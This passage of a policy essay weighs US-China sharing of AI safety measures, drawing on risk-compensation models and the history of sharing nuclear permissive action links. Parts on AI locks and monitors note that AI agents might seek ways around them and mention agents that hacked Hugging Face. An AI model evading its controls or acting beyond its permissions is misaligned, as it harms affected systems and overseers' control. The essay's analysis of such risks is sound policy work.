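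### Whether help encourages recklessness

The calculation so far depends on the rival using its safer system exactly as it used the old one. If the rival doubles its use, the accident risk returns to 2 percent. The benefit of 5 disappears, and the helper still loses 4*w* + 1.

This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when something becomes safer. It can matter even when it offsets only part of the safety gain. With *w* at 0.5, the help in the example is worthwhile only if the rival increases its use by less than 40 percent.

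The classic claim comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that American car safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that drivers who felt safer, for example because they wore seatbelts, drove more dangerously. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and others outside them did. A state considering whether to help its rival might worry that it is in the pedestrians' position, because the rival, like the driver, may accept a level of risk that suits itself but not the people across the border.

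Later research on cars is more reassuring, and Peltzman's strong claim has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths among vehicle occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering improvements seemed to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seatbelt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation.

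But ordinary driving may be a poor guide to AI. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its running example, points out that most drivers have little to gain from being as reckless as possible. Racing drivers have more to gain, because a little extra speed can win the race. The evidence of risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing. Countries racing to build the best AI seem to have incentives more like those of racing drivers than those of commuters.

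The essay also has a simple model in which compensation more than cancels a safety improvement. A developer chooses a level of capability, *C*, after others have done an amount of safety work, *S*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer gets *C* + *b* if catastrophe is avoided, where *b* is the value of life without the technology, and 0 otherwise. The developer does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *b*.

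When *b* = 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61 percent to 47 percent. The extra safety work makes the outcome worse because it makes the developer willing to take a gamble it would previously have refused. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes.

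The result depends on the developer being free to raise capability. If a rule held *C* at 1, the same safety work would increase the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 78 percent. Safety help is therefore much more valuable alongside a limit on use, but the United States and China have not agreed on one.

The essay suggests that some AI companies may already have responded to safety improvements by taking more risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable, and may have made some companies comfortable releasing more powerful ones. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a hypothetical case in which companies' systems are just as risky several years after a safety breakthrough as they were before it. Similarly, a government that trusts the coded locks on its nuclear weapons might keep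 more warheads on alert.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when the two states are more hostile. Bitter rivals are already willing to deploy dangerous versions of the technology, so making it safer changes their behaviour less. Milder competitors might otherwise wait, but a modest safety improvement can tempt them to deploy.

This supports the argument only up to a point. Hostility never lowers the overall risk in the model, and outside the model it also raises *w*. Governments are least willing to give safety help to the rivals it would be least likely to make reckless.

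### What a safety measure gives away

Safety work can also make AI more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. Human feedback is the standard case. If most safety techniques were like this, the gain of 4 in the example would be far too low, and sharing them would help the rival compete.

The reply is that some measures are safer to share than others. In the early 1960s, the United States described its basic nuclear locks to the Soviet Union, partly because, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the early designs were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets. They judge research on verification and common protocols to be easier areas for AI cooperation than shared infrastructure or evaluations. But they assessed only the risks of cooperation in each area and left the benefits to later work, so their ranking supports the claim that rivals can share some things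 safely but does not establish that those things are worth sharing.

Even a bare warning can reveal a laboratory's progress, because finding a new hazard usually requires advanced work. A competitor may therefore conclude that a breakthrough is close and speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models this problem. Laboratories with valuable leads have the most to lose from being chased, so they withhold more of their discoveries. Competitors know this and infer less progress from the warnings they do see.

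In the model, voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk of accidents, even though they provoke rivals to give chase. Rewarding laboratories for reporting more is less clearly helpful, because larger rewards produce more warnings but also make competitors respond more strongly to each one. A confidential channel with the same rewards reduces the chasing, since advanced laboratories can report without revealing their progress to everyone. The model concerns laboratories, and a confidential channel between two rival governments would not have quite the same advantage, because the warning would go to the competitor.

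The state receiving help also has reasons for suspicion, though supporters usually present the sharing problem from the giver's side. A safety tool from a rival might contain a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever built it, and the tool offers no protection if the receiver is afraid to install it.

### Whether an agreement can outlast a quarrel

The case for narrow agreements would be much weaker if rivals first had to become friends. Sun thinks they do not, at least for an incident channel. Chen welcomed the same talks but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built".

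Both could be right about different measures. A government can use a warning line while distrusting the other side, because it can check the warning against other evidence and loses little by answering the call. It needs more assurance before it gives up something valuable in return for a promise, though that assurance could come from verification as well as trust.

The best objection is that a government under pressure will use whatever leverage it has, including cooperation it values. This practice, called linkage, makes cooperation on one matter depend on what happens in another, such as trade or Taiwan. Nuclear security is a discouraging example. The two countries opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work. Experts from both countries still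 met at the centre in July 2026.

The worked example suggests that an agreement could also fail without anyone using it as leverage. A crisis over Taiwan could raise *w* from 0.5 to 1.5 by making a stronger rival seem much more dangerous. Help that had been worth +2 to the helper would then be worth −2, even though the AI system and the safety measure had not changed.

Some measures are less vulnerable to later quarrels than others. A government can stop answering a telephone or cancel a joint test, but it cannot take back a technique that its rival has already learned. Once the rival has installed it, the protection can continue even if relations worsen. This permanence also makes the decision to share a technique harder, because the government may come to regret it.

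The talks on AI have survived at least one recent dispute. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent announced that the two governments had established their AI dialogue. That is an easy test, since continuing to talk requires very little of either side. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed channel was easy to achieve, but doubted that the two countries would use it effectively. Harjani expected that "little will change" in the competition itself.

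## Sharing locks for nuclear weapons with rival states

The United States has considered helping a rival safeguard its nuclear weapons at least four times since 1961. It shared safety technology with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, but withheld it from China and Pakistan. Most of these decisions centred on coded locks, and people who want to share AI safeguards with China often cite them as the precedent.

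### What the locks do and why a rival should have them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The weapon's arming circuits stay disconnected until somebody enters the right code. The earliest PALs were three-digit combination locks. Some later ones had four digits so that two people could each hold half the code. One of the most advanced types takes a twelve-digit code.

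A thief might also bypass the lock by rewiring the weapon, so American engineers buried later PALs deep inside the weapon and added a protective skin. Breaking through the skin or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon unarmed until it detects the physical conditions of real use. For a missile warhead, these are hard acceleration, free fall and then deceleration, so someone who stole the warhead without the missile could not set it off. The device has to match the weapon's flight and electronics, which makes it harder to explain to another country than a combination lock.

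The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists PALs, operating procedures, security and safety rules among the measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A lock may only delay unauthorised use until guards arrive, and it does little for a country whose guards are unreliable.

The United States first wanted the locks for its own nuclear weapons in Europe. Around 1960, inspectors there found fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally ill person might try to fire one.

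In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the order and a memo from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four aims for the locks, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
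3. Stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make the weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that seized them.

Wiesner thought that existing safeguards had achieved part of the first aim, and that the fourth would need further research into weapons that destroy themselves if tampered with. The equipment available in 1962 was much cruder. Some bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner expected that the equipment would not make the weapons less reliable, citing its "simple nature". The whole programme would cost an estimated $23.4 million.

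The same locks on Soviet weapons would also have protected Americans. A missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many people as one launched on orders from Moscow, and an American president would have had minutes to work out which it was. An accidental explosion at a Soviet base might have looked like an American attack. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful or accurate, so the United States would have given up little by explaining how its locks worked.

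Sharing locks could still make a rival's arsenal more useful. American commanders resisted permissive action links (PALs) for years, then accepted them partly because they could spread locked weapons out more widely in a crisis without losing control of them. This was risk compensation, and Soviet commanders could have done the same.

### Why Washington helped some rivals and refused others

The shared danger did not lead Washington to help all four countries, and hostility did not stop it from helping the Soviet Union, the most hostile of them. American officials explained permissive action links (PALs) to the Soviets within months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but refused to share them with China in the 1990s, when the two countries were trading and exchanging scientists.

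Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain this in *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article in the European Journal of International Relations. He argues that it depends on how complex the device is and how well the two countries' engineers know each other.

A government can share a simple device by describing it. Once Soviet engineers heard that the Americans put a coded switch in the arming circuit, they could design their own without either country seeing the other's weapons.

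Complex devices require tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. An engineer may have to watch a colleague test a component, or hear why three earlier versions failed. These conversations get close to weapons secrets. The state giving help needs to know which questions it can safely answer, and the state receiving it needs to be confident that the device contains no hidden trap. Ding argues that regular exchanges between engineers build both the know-how and the trust. Without them, governments don't share complex technology even when sharing it would make both sides safer.

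Ding tested the theory on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| | Weak ties between engineers | Strong ties between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | No case |
| **Complex device** | China, 1990–99: not shared; Pakistan, 1998–2003: not shared | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union mainly through a speech. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, publicly described American safeguards against unauthorised use, including PALs, at a conference in Michigan. The administration wanted Moscow to take notice. American scientists could also explain the idea privately through Pugwash, a series of meetings where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. Proceedings from Pugwash (1963) list three members each from the United States and the Soviet Union on the organising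 committee for that year's conference, held in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in September.

It is less clear what the Soviets did with the idea. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote that they never had PALs and relied on people watching other people. A former Soviet general implied that they had technical controls of some kind. Some accounts date the first American approach to 1971 and report that the Soviets were not interested. Ding's theory is about what the sharing state does, so the case can support the theory even if the speech made no Soviet weapon safer, though that would seriously disappoint anyone who wants to copy the precedent.

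The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of nuclear weapons in countries that could barely pay the people guarding them. The US Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states. American and Russian weapons scientists had already worked together on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, and from 1992 their laboratories dealt with each other directly.

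In 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement for a Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let their weapons engineers discuss how to prevent accidents and unauthorised use. The engineers still could not share classified designs, and one way around this was "negative guidance". A Russian engineer could describe an approach, and an American who knew it was a dead end could advise against it without revealing what the United States did instead. This saved time and gave away little, but it was useful only if the Russians trusted the American and were frank about their own plans.

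Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 US officials became much more worried that extremists might steal one. They put together a package worth about $100 million to help secure the arsenal, but left out permissive action links (PALs). Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons in a war. The two countries had not had years of laboratory visits to ease that fear. The legal obstacle was also greater than for Russia, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries it does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states, including Pakistan, to make nuclear weapons.

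China is the most relevant case for AI. American scientists made nine trips to Chinese nuclear sites between 1990 and 1999, and their hosts repeatedly asked for help with locks but never received it. Ding considers the visits too few and too shallow to support the transfer of a complex technology. The contacts ended in 1999, after a congressional report accused China of stealing American weapons secrets.

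### The Chinese exchanges as Siegfried Hecker remembers them

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997, and helped build its relationship with China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) agrees with Ding that personal ties mattered. His account also suggests that officials in Washington repeatedly prevented people with those ties from discussing locks.

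Hecker dates the first Chinese request to 1982, well before Ding's case begins. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos who had argued for PALs in 1961, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. The Chinese gave him free access to the base, asked many questions about American weapons and requested help with PALs. Agnew took the request to the Department of Energy, which refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

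The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason to refuse to share the locks with China, because it counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had tested one in 1964. American secrecy law may have been the greater obstacle. Nobody seems to have cited a lack of familiarity between the engineers when explaining the refusal to Agnew.

The 1982 refusal also counts against Ding's theory in another way. About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981, so the United States could have described a simple design to the Chinese, as it had to the Soviets. According to the theory, weak ties should not have prevented this. Ding could reply that the Chinese wanted something more advanced, or already knew the basic idea from public sources. But if they already knew the idea and needed nothing more, they had little reason to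 ask.

Contacts still grew, and in June 1990 a Los Alamos group visited Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Hecker regards only two of the five Americans as full nuclear weapons scientists. The other three worked in intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it. The visits therefore served to collect intelligence as well as build trust, so it is hard to judge the strength of the ties from the number of visits.

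Both sides also withheld information or access. In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to the headquarters of the Chinese weapons programme in Mianyang. The programme tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week, but the hosts did not mention it. Hecker learned only later that the test had been a step towards more advanced warheads. Earlier that year, the Department of Energy had refused a Chinese request to visit the American test site in Nevada.

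Hecker came back convinced that there was a real safety problem. That May, Los Alamos had concluded in a paper for the Department of Energy that China relied on careful handling to prevent accidents because its weapons lacked some built-in protections. They did not appear to be "one-point safe", that is, designed so that an accidental detonation at one point in the explosives around the core would not cause a nuclear blast. Los Alamos also suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China, and Russia had gained whatever insight came from providing it.

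Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, and to include weapons safety, which particularly interested the Chinese. But the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, the systems that account for nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the laboratories' dealings with China, and most of Washington worried about spying and about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Los Alamos worked within these limits but lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons designers. The programme's main achievement was a demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of technology for protecting nuclear materials.

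Then a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated Chinese acquisition of American technology. Its report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. Scholars at Stanford University replied that the report contained factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and had probably used it to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also noted that laboratory contacts could be valuable for safety and weapons control.

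The exchanges stopped anyway. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, a senior Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. The American official in charge could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Chinese colleagues told Hecker that the wording mattered so much because many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and even friends and family had treated the country's most honoured weapons scientists as thieves.

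Hecker is not a neutral witness. He had proposed much of the programme that the Cox Report ended, and the report also damaged Los Alamos. The story of the 1982 request also relies on what Agnew remembered years later. But Hecker's account includes details that do not help the case for cooperation, such as the hidden nuclear test, and its broad sequence of events is plausible.

### Whether ties or politics decided the outcome

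Four cases are very few for a theory with two causes. Only one involved sharing a complex technology with a rival, and that rival, Russia in 1994, was unusual in several ways. It was poor, its government wanted American help, and many Americans no longer thought of it as an enemy. Any of these could explain why the United States shared more with Russia than with China. The United States was also the sharing state in all four cases. Britain or France, with different secrecy laws and legislatures, might have behaved differently with the same technical ties.

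The main alternative explanation is that politicians determined the outcome in China's case. On this view, the engineers had enough contact to begin discussing locks, but officials refused in 1982, narrowed the programme in 1994 and could not agree on a letter a decade later. Weak ties look more like a result of these decisions than their cause. At least for China, Hecker's account supports this explanation more than it supports Ding's.

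McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, offers a more general political explanation, based on three attempts at cooperation between Washington and Moscow in the 1950s and 1960s, none of which involved locks. McDonnell concludes that great powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear matters when neither side expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide.

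The first of these conditions fits three of Ding's cases quite well. A combination lock gave the Soviets no advantage. Russia and the United States could exchange knowledge more or less as equals, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054. China had carried out about 45, and Hecker acknowledges that it "would clearly have more to learn". An official in Washington could see that China would gain more from an exchange, even without a theory of tacit knowledge.

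Relative gains explain Pakistan's case less well. Pakistan was not competing with the United States for global power, Washington badly wanted its weapons secure, and money was available. If relative gains were the main obstacle, the package should have included the locks. Pakistan feared a kill switch, as Ding's theory would predict when engineers barely know each other, but the legal objection alone could also have kept the locks out.

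The two explanations are compatible up to a point. Politicians decide whether engineers may meet, and engineers who have met for years can do things that politicians could not arrange quickly. The civilian exchanges with China show the value of long contact. When Hecker raised the danger of nuclear terrorism in 2004, Chinese colleagues replied that it was not a problem in China. It took several visits and workshops to persuade them otherwise. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 Chinese facilities. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a later Stanford programme, from 2014 to 2020, that could draw on the same long relationships between scientists.

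Strong ties between engineers are probably necessary for sharing complex safety technology, but they are not enough. Separating the effect of these ties from the effect of relations between governments would require a case where the engineers were close but their governments were hostile, or where the governments were friendly but the engineers were strangers. Pakistan comes closest to the second kind, but a single ambiguous case is weak evidence.

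### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on AI and later led the research organisation RAND, has called for an AI equivalent of PALs. Supporters of the idea also cite the commission's 2021 report. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes an explicit comparison with PALs and says the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. But it warns against advancing Chinese capabilities in the process, and suggests that risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work.

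Whether an AI safeguard resembles the locks of 1962 depends on where it is placed. Wiesner's four aims are useful for making the comparison because AI developers face versions of all four.

Safeguards against a single reckless insider are the easiest to share. A laboratory can require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, or any experiment that gives a model access to the open internet. One government can explain this rule to another in a sentence, and a company in Beijing can apply it without seeing any American software.

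To keep control of an AI system during a crisis, an army could use something even closer to a PAL: a switch between the system and the equipment it operates, which blocks the system's commands until an authorised officer enters a code. The engineers who build the switch need to know about the equipment, but not how the model was trained. The United States could describe this arrangement in a public speech, as McNaughton did with PALs.

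Monitoring is harder to classify. Many developers use a second model to read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The idea is simple and widely known, but building a version that catches someone planning a cyberattack without blocking ordinary programmers takes many examples and a lot of adjustment. Engineers could help each other with something like negative guidance, by saying which methods had failed. Even that might reveal how to get past the methods that remain.

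Wiesner's last aim, making a stolen weapon useless, has no good counterpart in AI, because anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them if the model is open-weight, can retrain a copy to remove its safety features. A safeguard that survived retraining would have to be part of the model itself. Sharing one would probably mean sharing training data, methods and the results of failed experiments, which a competitor also needs to build a better model. Such a safeguard is the AI equivalent of the complex devices in Ding's table, and it would be the most useful kind of PAL for AI.

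The comparison also fails for loss of control, because AI agents like those that hacked Hugging Face might look for a way around their locks, which a nuclear weapon does not do. A lock that depends on software therefore needs to keep improving as models do, and a single speech about how it works would soon be out of date.

The AI safeguards that are simple enough to share as an idea are mostly public already, so Beijing needs a reason to require them more than an explanation of how they work. Sharing the ones it could not easily develop alone would require engineering ties that the two countries lack. American and Chinese academics often work together, but few of them build or guard the most capable models. They can still introduce the people who do. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged most of the early contacts between Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons programme.

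RAND's caution about technical subjects is sensible in the short term, but it conflicts with another lesson RAND draws from PALs, that early engagement between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Diplomats who meet to agree on incident reports will not learn how each other's engineers think. If the United States might one day want to share a complex safeguard, engineers from both countries need to start meeting well before then, perhaps to work on the technical side of incident reporting. The first Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in 1978, but a formal exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories did not begin until 16 years later, and it lasted less than five years.

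## Which areas of AI safety research rivals can share

If American and Chinese engineers did start meeting, they would need a subject that helps both countries without giving either one a weapon. Universities' rules for working with foreign partners mostly concern who the partner is. A university checks names against sanctions lists, for example, and looks for military ties. Bucknall and colleagues noticed that few of these rules consider what is special about a particular technology, and proposed a way of judging AI safety research by its subject.

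### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues begin with four risks to a state that cooperates with a rival. The joint research might make the world's best AI systems more capable, or it might help the rival more than the state itself. It might also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid if researchers are studying how AI could attack it, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

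Shared research can make AI more capable everywhere, which is a different problem from helping the rival more. Suppose American models score 100 on some scale of ability and Chinese models score 90. A project that adds 5 to both scores leaves the American lead at 10, but each country now faces a more capable rival. A project that adds 2 to the American score and 7 to the Chinese score cuts the lead to 5.

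They then assess these risks in four areas of research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared tools, from free testing software to a jointly owned computing centre. The table gives the rating for each risk in each area and the main reason for it.

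| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal. It checks claims about a system and does not improve it. Partners can avoid the few methods that might reveal new abilities. | Minimal. Partners can limit the checks to properties that both already know about. | Minimal to moderate. Work on hardware checks may reveal chip designs, though some methods do not depend on them. | Minimal to moderate. A partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance. Open development makes this harder. |
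| **Protocols** | Minimal. They write down existing knowledge. | Minimal. Partners can stick to what both sides know. | Minimal. Most of the knowledge is public, and partners can leave out sensitive subjects. | Minimal. Nobody handles the other side's AI systems, though states have used standards to help themselves. |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate. General tools help all AI research, but researchers have many others. | Minimal to moderate. A rival could use the tools for its own models, but partners might notice. | Moderate. New systems may build on national ones and reveal details of them. | Moderate. A partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor. |
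| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate. Testing methods can improve models, but much less than direct work on them does. | Minimal to moderate. The rival learns how to get the best performance from a model. | Moderate. Tests of weapons or hacking skills need specialist knowledge. | Minimal to moderate. Joint testing may give a rival access to a model, but serious tampering would probably not go unnoticed. |

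Because of these ratings, Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas, but they do not advise against trying the other two. They based the ratings on argument and examples and did not measure how much a joint project helps a rival.

The ranking also depends on which version of each area Bucknall and colleagues had in mind. Verification scores well because partners can avoid its riskier methods. Evaluations score worse because tests of hacking or biological weapons skills need secret knowledge, but partners could avoid those tests too. As Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, testing whether a model produces false or biased answers would reveal little secret knowledge. Verification becomes riskier outside the laboratory, because an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees its security systems. A government that approved all verification research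 and banned all joint evaluations would therefore allow some risky projects and block some that carry little risk.

The rating for sabotage through protocols looks too low to me, at least for detailed technical standards. Encryption standards offer evidence both ways. In 2001 the United States adopted AES, an encryption standard designed by two Belgians, after cryptographers around the world had tried to break it in an open competition. A few years later, American and international standards bodies approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and the American standards agency dropped the generator the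 following year.

A protocol with detailed specifications for protecting model weights might leave room for such a trick, but one that only tells companies to test their models before release does not. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing verification tools in public and rewarding people who find flaws in them, and the AES competition suggests the same remedy here.

Protocols carry the least technical risk, but they are more exposed to politics than the other areas, as Bucknall and colleagues concede, because each government will want the version that suits its own firms.

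Their ratings leave out benefits, which is a serious limitation because risk and benefit often rise together. Sharing protocols is safe largely because they contain little that either side doesn't already know. They can still be useful if they lead a government to require a precaution that its companies understand but skip. Verification tools may be more useful if rivals develop them together, since each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped build. A foreign partner's languages could also improve evaluations. For example, a Chinese tester might find failures in Chinese that an American team would miss.

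### How safety research makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a capability externality because it helped turn language models into useful assistants. A newly trained model only continues text. If asked how to treat a burn, it may produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

To change this, developers collect several answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

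*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*)))

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of people would choose it. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

A rater may prefer one answer because it refuses to help a poisoner and another because it explains a tax form clearly. Both judgements feed into the same score, so the training makes the model both safer and more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The smaller model also made up facts less often. A rival given this method as safety help would therefore also have gained a much better product.

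Researchers can partly separate the two effects. In 2023 a team at Peking University trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. A laboratory could in principle share its examples of harmful answers and withhold its examples of helpful ones. But the training technique works for any preference, so an army could use it to make a model follow orders it used to refuse.

OpenAI and the Peking University team have both published their work on training models with human feedback, so neither country can keep the method secret. The difficult decisions are about whether to share newer methods that only a few laboratories know.

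Evaluations have a similar side effect. To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers need to see its best performance, because a determined criminal would try many ways of asking. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation. One early technique was to add "let's think step by step" to the question. In 2022 this raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent, with no change to the model. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers later put the same instruction into some reasoning models.

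A tester who explains how to bring out a model's full hacking ability also explains how to hack with it. The test itself can also help a rival, because a laboratory that wants a more dangerous model can use the score to measure its progress.

Governments could exchange the scores and keep the elicitation techniques private, but the scores would then be harder to interpret, because a low score may result from a weak model or from poor testing. When Kimi K3 scored poorly in the July 2026 hacking test, for example, an outsider could reasonably have asked whether the testers had got the best out of it.

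Bucknall and colleagues expect evaluations to have little effect on the global frontier, because companies already put far more effort into improving their models directly. That is plausible for widely known techniques, but less reassuring for two countries whose AI capabilities are only months apart, because one good unpublished technique might change the gap between them.

### What the United States and China share already

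The two countries share mostly published knowledge. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked with the European Union and the United Nations on the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026 under the name International AI Safety Report.

The contributors review existing research, so no government has to disclose anything secret. Officials on both sides can then use the same summary of the evidence even if they want different policies. But a review of published work cannot include what companies haven't published, and it goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so it could not cover that incident. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments may try to make such reports serve national interests.

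The Singapore Consensus is an agreement among researchers about which safety questions to study. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore in April 2025 to prepare it. They divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also looked for research that competitors could share because keeping it secret would give them little advantage. The document does not oblige anyone to share results, which is harder for rivals than agreeing on what to study.

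Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone a little further towards practical arrangements. They recommended research on verification at Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for limits on dangerous AI behaviour that countries could verify. Both recommendations fit the Bucknall ranking, but the scientists could not commit their governments to either.

Company safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will identify and manage dangerous abilities, are an example of protocols developing in parallel. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed safety commitments released by a government-linked research academy. The two sets of commitments are a reasonable starting point for comparison, although companies can use similar words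 for quite different practices.

Joint testing has mostly been among allies. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024. That year, an international network of government AI institutes ran a trial using testing software from Britain and Singapore. China was not a founding member of the network, and it did not help run the 2026 tests of the Chinese Kimi models.

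Allies are also trying to agree on better procedures. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described how it would work with companies, and with bodies such as its American counterpart, on best practices that might later become formal standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that some risks now appear while developers are still building a model. Testing shortly before release may be too late for these risks.

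The United States and China are planning an exchange on that kind of test. In mid-September 2026, Washington was only open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). By 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could name specific subjects. In a speech that The Straits Times reported, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) also lists keeping human judgement in command of the technology, alongside the incident channel agreed in September.

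Bessent described an expectation, and the risk of the exchange depends on what "best practices" come to include. The governments could compare lists of dangers to test for, or decide how long outside testers should have with a model. They could agree that developers of open-weight models should repeat the tests after removing the safety training, as a malicious user would. These are all at the safer end of the Bucknall table. If officials exchange test questions and elicitation techniques, they will be sharing evaluations in the riskier sense.

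Shared infrastructure is further away. An international computing centre for safety research would let researchers study models too large for a university to run. Its supporters compare it with the International Space Station, which combines American and Russian equipment. But Bucknall and colleagues also mention ITER, a fusion project between rival powers that is nine years behind schedule. A delay that long would be more serious in AI, where the technology changes faster.

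### Sharing what AI finds out about encryption

A discovery about encryption is harder to place in the Bucknall table, because the knowledge needed to protect a system can also help an attacker break it. Much of internet security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read private messages or impersonate a bank.

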